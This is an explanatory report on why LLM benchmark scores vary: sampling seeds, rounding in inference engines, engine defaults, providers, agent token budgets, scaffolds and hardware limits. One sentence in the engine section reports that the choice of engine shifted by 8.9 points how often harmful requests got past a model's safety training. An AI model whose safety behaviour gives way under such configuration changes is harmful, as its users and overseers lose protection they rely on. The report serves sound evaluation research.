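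The comparison with o1 was weaker because DeepSeek copied o1's AIME score from OpenAI, having had difficulty accessing the model from China. R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than a fifth of one question.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend a temperature of zero and a fixed seed rather than sampling, and found that three repeats were then usually enough. They tested models on questions about compass directions that needed one- or two-word answers, so their tests could not show problems these settings might cause in longer replies. Even with such short answers, switching to these settings raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on their larger test from 55% to 59%, the kind of shift Miller warns about.

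Greedy decoding is reasonable for short answers if evaluators disclose it. The case for averaging scores over several sampled runs is much stronger for reasoning models, because customers use these models with sampling and greedy decoding can degrade long replies.

Blackwell and colleagues also suggest a useful way to report stability, the prediction interval. It gives the range in which someone else's average should fall if they repeat the experiment with the same number of runs:

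average ± t × s × √(2/K)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a multiplier from a standard table, close to 2 when K is large. For the small DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, the range is 6 points either way with ten runs and 2 points either way with 64 runs. Reporting this range is one way to give the "stated precision" required by ACM's definition of a reproduced result.

### A protocol and its cost

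These papers disagree about details but fit together into a workable procedure for a small test:

- Run every model in the comparison yourself, with the same harness and version of the questions, instead of copying published scores.
- Sample at the settings each developer recommends, or tune them on other questions, and set a token limit that rarely cuts off a reply.
- Average at least ten runs with different seeds.
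- Calculate the standard error from the average score on each question, and compare models question by question, with an exact or Bayesian method if there are few questions.
- Publish the settings, the number of runs and the models' full replies.

Ten runs is the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues propose. Zhu and colleagues would calculate the number from the spread between runs:

K ≥ (z × s / ε)²

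where ε is the error the tester will accept. For a margin of one point at 90% confidence, DeepSeek's four distilled models needed between 73 and 116 runs on AIME 2024, but only 14 to 28 on the larger GPQA-Diamond.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the claimed gain. With a spread of 5.9 points, about six runs of each model are enough to detect a ten-point gain on the same 30 questions 80% of the time, while a three-point gain requires about sixty.

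Sixty-four runs of AIME produce 1,920 replies, which could total 63 million tokens at DeepSeek's limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. Sixty-four runs of GPQA-Diamond produce 12,672 replies. A company that trains large models can easily afford this, but a small team may have to test fewer models or fewer versions of its own.

For the same total number of answers, adding questions improves precision more than repeating the same ones, as in Yang's pass@k comparisons. In Miller's example, ten answers to each of 30 questions give a standard error of 5.8 points, while one answer to each of 300 questions gives 2.9. But AIME adds only 30 questions a year, and hard new problems with reliable answers are expensive to write.

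## Inference engines, hardware and providers, 2025 and 2026

Averaging over seeds deals with variation from random sampling, but a model's replies to the same question often vary even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies shared the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

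### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, and rounds to 1,010.

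Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the total. In BF16, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.008, but adding the 0.0027 last gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, both orders give the same total.

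A model computes a vast number of such sums for every token. Kernels, small programs that run on the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), do this work. A server processes requests from many customers together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one customer's reply therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

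Yuan and colleagues give a different and more common explanation, that cores working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results down to the last bit. The kernels in a language model give repeatable results as long as the batch stays the same. The dispute doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose.

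Most rounding differences are too small to change the choice of token, but sometimes two candidates have almost the same probability. In one of Yuan's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token soon changes those that follow. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them on a busy server. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

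### Twelve set-ups for one greedy run

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of the score on AIME 2024 across the 12, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
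| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, slightly more precise than BF16. The top two models are reasoning models, and their long replies give a small difference more chances to affect the result.

The 9.15 is a standard deviation, though the paper's summary describes it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which sounds like the gap between the best and worst results. With 12 scores on a 30-question test, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst are at least 20 percentage points apart. The summary's "9,000 tokens difference in response length" is also a standard deviation, calculated for each question and then averaged. For the two models that don't write long reasoning, the same measure was 211 and 119 tokens.

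Nine points is about the most AIME scores would typically vary if every set-up were a fresh random sample. So on this test, moving a greedy run to another machine can change the score as much as changing the seed of a sampled run, and the tester may not know that chance has affected the result. On the much larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

Averaging over many runs helps here too. Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models in BF16 on AIME, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and averaging 64 runs in each of six set-ups. Across the set-ups, the models' average scores had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9 points. Ordinary sampling noise would produce about as much variation, though the paper attributes it mainly to rounding. The Qwen-based model's average varied more in FP32 (0.7 points) than in BF16 (0.4 points).

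Yuan and colleagues advise averaging several sampled runs, or using FP32 for a single greedy one. FP32 makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, although the order of the sums can still vary. On MATH500, replies from the Qwen-based model differed between set-ups for more than 90% of problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time. Yuan and colleagues also released LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32, and uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

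### Keeping the order fixed

The other approach is to make every kernel add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant kernels that do this, and with them all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The fixed order is slower because it sometimes leaves cores idle. On the vLLM engine, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with one kernel improved.

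vLLM and SGLang, two popular engines, soon added modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode as building on the Thinking Machines kernels. On a shared server the mode can slow down everyone. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second on SGLang with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to about 415.

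LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels, then rechecks recent ones in fixed-size blocks so that the sums are always done in the same order. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests never had to go back, and requests that don't have to be repeatable skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler method, which uses padding so that the kernels always receive work of a controlled shape, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its repeatable kernels add only about 1.8% to response time, but that comparison is with ordinary kernels rather than batch-invariant ones, so these figures don't show which method is faster.

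Some of the modes also fail to deliver what their names suggest. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and counted a match only if every bit agreed. They varied the batch, the way the engine split up the prompt, whether it was reading or writing the text, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. Adding up their four kinds of test gives 784 comparisons per model:

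| Engine and mode | Matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 kernels | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton kernels | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 kernels | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton kernels | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

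This is a severe test, since a difference in the last bit rarely changes the reply, and vLLM's developers promise only that the size and order of the batch won't affect the results. But even when Qin and colleagues varied only the batch, vLLM's mode gave matching results on Gemma in at most 242 of 296 comparisons. The mode's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, labels it a beta version and doesn't list Gemma 3 among the models on which the developers have checked it. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed every comparison but ran more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

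Even a deterministic mode that works perfectly makes results repeatable only on one installation, because another type of GPU or version of the software may round differently. The mode also doesn't make a score more accurate. If rounding alone can move a model's AIME score by 20 points, a deterministic mode returns the same one of the possible scores every time. That is very useful for finding bugs and for letting others check a result, but measuring how good the model is still requires many questions or many sampled runs.

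### Six ways to run the same model

Rounding should have no preferred direction, so it adds noise without favouring any model. An engine can also change the test itself. For *The Silent Hyperparameter*, David Pape, Jonathan Evertz and Lea Schönherr ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and, as a reference, on Hugging Face's transformers library. The four benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, and one test each of factual knowledge and programming. They kept everything else the same, including the GPU, the FP16 format and greedy decoding. They prepared the prompts outside the engines and sent one request at a time, which removed the effect of batching.

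The GSM8K results for three of the models show two very different patterns:

| Engine | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 90.8% | 84.2% | 78.5% |
| llama.cpp | 90.5% | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 90.5% | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| vLLM | 90.5% | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| LMDeploy | 90.5% | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 90.8% | 74.3% | 61.9% |

For the DeepSeek model, the gap between the reference and Ollama is 16.6 points, the largest in the study. The two gave different answers to 27% of the questions. But four of the six rows agree to within half a point on all three models, and Qwen3 has almost the same score in every row.

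Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two defaults. Many models use a special token to mark the start of the text. By default, Ollama added one even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Their own template had presumably already supplied one, so the prompt contained the token twice. Qwen3 was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start token.

Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has recently written. The penalty can prevent loops in ordinary prose, but a model working through arithmetic has to write the same numbers and symbols again and again. Pape and colleagues removed each default separately:

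| Ollama on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original defaults | 74.3% | 61.9% |
| Without the added start token | 82.6% | 69.2% |
| Without the repetition penalty | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| Reference library | 84.2% | 78.5% |

For Llama, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the gap to the reference score. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap, so the effects of the two defaults must partly overlap or something else must differ. The paper reports no result with both defaults removed. LMDeploy added a start token for the DeepSeek model too, and removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%, level with the other engines.

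Without these defaults, smaller differences remained, but none consistently raised or lowered benchmark scores. Most engines store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. Switching this off changed GPQA-Diamond scores by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, and the direction depended on the engine and model. When two tokens had exactly equal scores, LMDeploy could pick either one.

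Across all 20 model-benchmark pairs, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points. Most of the gaps on GPQA-Diamond and the programming test were between 3 and 6 points. These could be chance, since six slightly different sets of replies to fewer than 200 questions will not score the same. The paper averages 12 seeds for each result, but this hardly helps under greedy decoding because most engines produced exactly the same score with every seed.

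The researchers tested other set-ups and found similarly large gaps on a different GPU (17.2 points for the DeepSeek model) and at a temperature of 0.7. The choice of engine also made a difference of 8.9 percentage points to how often harmful requests got past the DeepSeek model's safety training.

The engine rarely changed how the models ranked. Five engines and four benchmarks gave 20 rankings of the five models, and 19 matched the reference. In the exception, LMDeploy put the DeepSeek model one question ahead of Qwen3 4B on GPQA-Diamond, while the reference had Qwen3 five questions ahead.

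This is reassuring for a tester who runs every model on one engine, at least when the models' scores are as far apart as most of these were. It is less reassuring for readers of published tables, which often combine scores from different engines. On GSM8K, Llama beats the DeepSeek model by 5.8 points when both run on the reference library, but it would trail by 4.2 points if its score came from Ollama and DeepSeek's came from the reference library.

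### How often papers name the engine

A reader can spot such a mixture only if the papers name their engines. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and services in use, then searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 papers in which the researchers had run openly available text models.

Three-quarters of these papers linked to code or a project page, mostly on GitHub. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories, 460 had disappeared or contained no code, 1,778 had code but no list of the software it needed, and 3,860 had both. So about 43% of the 9,018 papers came with a list that might help a reader work out the engine, though it may not give version numbers. Among the 2,257 papers with no code link, 36% named the engine in the text.

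The paper concludes that nobody could reconstruct the software behind the 1,778 repositories that don't list it. This is slightly overstated, because some of the accompanying papers may name their engine in the text, and the survey counts papers that do so only among those without usable code.

### Providers

Many testers pay a provider to run the model, so they never choose an engine. Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in scores for open models, ahead of the prompt and temperature. On GPQA-Diamond, it could not distinguish the effects of the prompt and temperature from chance.

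Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs. Scores differed for every model. Many of the causes were faults in the service:

- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived.
- Some sent back empty replies, or cut replies off before they reached the length limit.
- Some had a lower length limit than they advertised.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, so an OpenAI model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

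Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. This is a sensible way to judge a provider, but it overstates how much provider faults affect careful benchmark results. For its own published scores, Epoch AI normally retries until no errors remain. Faults were more common with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with the older Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for new models.

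The format of the request can also affect scores. Most providers accept a standard format that OpenAI introduced, but it doesn't support every feature of every model. Epoch AI cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own format and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared providers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025. It ran the test 32 times with each provider at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores and then the updated ones five days later:

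| Provider | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had used an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, which probably explains its score. Azure's customers could not have found the cause by checking their own settings, which requested high effort. A paper that reported "gpt-oss-120b, high" would have matched those settings, even though the model had run at medium.

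Outsiders can sometimes detect such differences from the replies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes one method, Model Equality Testing, which tests whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. In *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero and measured how much the replies differed from those of a trusted copy. The results varied substantially between providers, and Groq's were consistent with the nearly full-precision service it advertised. A large difference shows that a provider runs the model in another way, but it doesn't show that the answers are worse. Epoch AI notes that such methods need a correct local copy of the model and details that providers often don't reveal.

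### What testers can report

Pape and colleagues recommend that testers report different things depending on how much they control:

| How the tester runs the model | What to report |
|---|---|
| On their own machines | Engine and version, exact model file and number format, hardware, decoding settings, prompt template, optimisation settings |
| Through one provider | Provider, exact model name, date, every setting sent, any version or fingerprint returned |
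| Through a router such as OpenRouter | Router and version, routing rule, provider and model for each request, retries and substitutions |

The scheme is realistic, since nobody can report an engine that a provider keeps secret. For the lower two rows, though, even full disclosure may not let anyone reproduce the test. Pape and colleagues advise testers in these cases to rerun important tests and to present the results as true as of a certain date.

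A system fingerprint is a code that a provider returns with each reply to identify its current configuration. OpenAI introduced one alongside a seed setting, and describes replies as "mostly" deterministic when the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells the same models, warns that replies still commonly vary in that case. When the fingerprint changes, the customer can't tell from it what changed. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user points out that OpenAI has marked the seed as outdated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

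### Conformance tests for providers

Willison argued that the developers of open models should publish a conformance suite, a set of test cases that any provider or customer could run to check an installation. Such a suite is harder to write because models don't always give the same reply to the same prompt. It has to compare scores or general behaviour, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure. OpenAI published a compatibility test for gpt-oss.

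The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with its K2 Vendor Verifier, a test for providers that run its Kimi K2 models. The test concentrates on tool calls, the structured messages a model produces to make software do something, such as run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents one version of the test, the verifier sends a provider the same prompts that Moonshot used and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same places as on Moonshot's own service.

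vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's run of the test on a standard installation of vLLM. It produced 218 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The main fault was that vLLM discarded an option that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn to the prompt, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template printed as stray brackets and quotation marks. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text.

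More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, and the service also tidies the records of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. The published model includes neither feature, so a provider can run it exactly as released and still score worse on the test. The test therefore measures how closely a provider matches Moonshot's product more than whether it runs the model correctly.

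Moonshot AI also competes with the providers it tests. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the verifier as a way to choose a provider and advertises the "major performance boost" from Moonshot's own service. The test is open source, so rivals can at least check the results.

Moonshot AI released a broader version of its test suite with Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong decoding settings caused many complaints about low benchmark scores, so Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. The new suite first checks that a provider also enforces the limits on such settings. Five benchmarks follow, each aimed at a particular kind of fault. AIME 2025, for example, requires long replies, which expose key-value cache errors and damage from quantization that short tests miss. Moonshot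 has not released the fifth, a programming test for agents, because it depends on a separate test environment.

The whole suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which a provider can afford but most customers cannot. A provider can also change its software after passing. Moonshot plans to keep testing providers and to publish the results as a ranking.

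## Agents' budgets, scaffolds and machines, 2025 and 2026

An agent test like the one Moonshot held back needs a scaffold, a machine for the agent to work on, and a rule for when the agent must stop.

Suppose a tester asks an agent to fix a bug in a calendar program. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model replies with a command, the machine runs it, and the scaffold adds the output to the record and calls the model again. Each round is a turn. The agent continues until it submits a fix or reaches a limit on turns, time, money or tokens.

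The record grows with every turn, and the model rereads all of it each time. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 50 turns processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.6 million tokens. A run of 100 turns processes about 10 million, so a run twice as long uses roughly four times as many tokens. Eventually the record becomes too long for the model to read at once. Some scaffolds then have the model summarise the older turns and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Without compaction, the run has to end.

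The tester also decides how many times the agent may submit an answer, and whether it finds out if an answer was right.

### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test of these settings. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The researchers ran three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, all in one simple scaffold, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. Each model tried every task ten times, five with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right and five with only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

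Agents could submit up to 999 times, and the scaffold summarised old turns once the record passed 130,000 tokens. The software ended the run if another model classified three submissions in a row as the same answer.

McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests. Ten models had tried a set of 71 short puzzles, and five models had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

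| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual public budget (tokens) | Budget in this test | Average gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
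| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Hacking puzzles | 71 | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The researchers estimated the ranges from their own runs, because public tests of those two benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain, because each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

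The paper also asks which scores were still rising when the budget ran out. It estimates the slope of each curve from the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as still rising if its slope is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, the curves were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench, all ten on the hacking puzzles, and three of five on The Last Ones. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and every model's curve was flat on HealthBench.

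The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in budget is very low. It equals 0.3 points per doubling, and each TerminalBench curve averages 430 runs, so two runs that first succeeded in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as rising. The evidence from hacking is stronger. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

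Hardly any HealthBench run came near the cap of 10 million tokens. The software stopped at least 99.5% of runs for repeating an answer, and the curve carries each run's best score forward to the cap. This makes HealthBench look like the clearest case of extra computation being useless, even though hardly any runs used that much. Without tools, these models soon ran out of different answers to a medical question. Nobody yet knows what they would do with 10 million tokens if something kept them working.

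AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account for a wider audience published in July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The gains in the longer paper, 1.3 and 0.3 points, are smaller because they are measured from the most generous public budgets, whereas 1 million tokens is near the bottom of both ranges. A TerminalBench score may therefore be much too low if the tester set a tight limit, but it is probably close to the best this scaffold can do if the limit was generous.

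The July account also shows that the token budget can change how fast the field seems to be advancing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models on AISI's hacking puzzles, the 80% time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every eight months at the smaller budget would double every five months at the larger one.

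Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for it. The task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating this as a benefit of extra computation. A bigger job takes an agent more tokens just as it takes a person more hours, and the agent's cost may stay a constant fraction of what the person would charge. That seems right, and it makes small budgets harder to justify, because stopping an agent at 2.5 million tokens is a bad way to find out whether it can do a job that needs 30 million.

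### When the agent learns whether it was right

Letting agents resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised the share of questions they solved by 25.2 percentage points when the software showed them whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. With this feedback, an agent can keep trying answers until one is accepted. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where attackers know when they have got into a database, but not for most expert-level questions.

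The curves without feedback also depend on the answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced that submission with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro. The main curves are therefore closer to pass@k than to the success rate a customer would get by accepting whatever the agent delivers.

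Because this scoring rule keeps each run's best submission, no curve can go down, although longer work can make an answer worse. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher reasoning effort gave the same or lower accuracy. Their high setting allowed Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so this is weak evidence about much larger budgets.

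The answer key matters again when testers compare one long run with several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten runs and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
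| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

On the last three, short runs caught up with one long run only when the total budget was near its cap, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

The HealthBench gain is doubtful. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers on a continuous scale, and an answer passed if it scored at least 0.38. The researchers compared its marks with those of two stronger models and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24. They argue that these errors cancel out because they go up as often as down, but that is true of an average, not of the best score out of ten. Suppose every answer to a question deserves 0.20. One marking would pass it about 23% of the time, and at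 least one of ten independent markings would pass it about 92% of the time. The real errors cluster on particular questions, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from marking errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same marker passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so that gain is much more reliable.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings of agents at different token budgets to tell when starting again is better than continuing. If the best of ten independent attempts competes against one more attempt, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the ten win with odds of 10 to 1, or a 400-point Elo advantage. Any agent can therefore gain 400 points from ten times the tokens by making repeated fresh attempts, provided something can pick out the best one. Across four benchmarks, every agent's single long session eventually gained less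 than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens.

### The scaffold

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent test. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reads both as percentage points.)

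According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and models scored significantly higher afterward. The page now shows only results from the new version by default.

A bigger surprise came from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had tested every model on it in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the HAL team, gives the results for four models:

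| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in one column and last in the other. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so a two-point gap is a difference of one task, but the 36-point jump for Opus 4.5 is too large to be chance. Correcting the grading of nine tasks then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.

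The HAL team isn't sure what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The better result also cost less, with the Claude Code run at $87, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and the CORE-Agent run at $169, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

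Results depend on the scaffold in other tests too. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. *WybeCoder* (2026), which tests agents on writing programs with proofs that they work, compared a single agent with a team that splits the job into smaller goals. The team did much better with Gemini 3 but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, Kimi K2.5 holds 27th, 28th and 31st place in three scaffolds, at listed costs of $0.33, $0.53 and $1.07. It ranks highest and costs least in its own developer's scaffold.

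### The machine

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its own computing cluster. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces this to the way memory and processor limits were enforced. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task the amounts the benchmark recommends but killed any task that went over, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short excesses.

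Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model and the same harness. The post gives figures for three of them:

| Resources | Failures caused by infrastructure | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | no detectable change |
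| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented infrastructure failures in runs that would have failed the task anyway. Beyond that, scores rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the memory must have been helping agents solve tasks. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory but crashes one with little memory before they have written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed on both machines, so a memory limit favours some models' habits over others'.

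The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills a task. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

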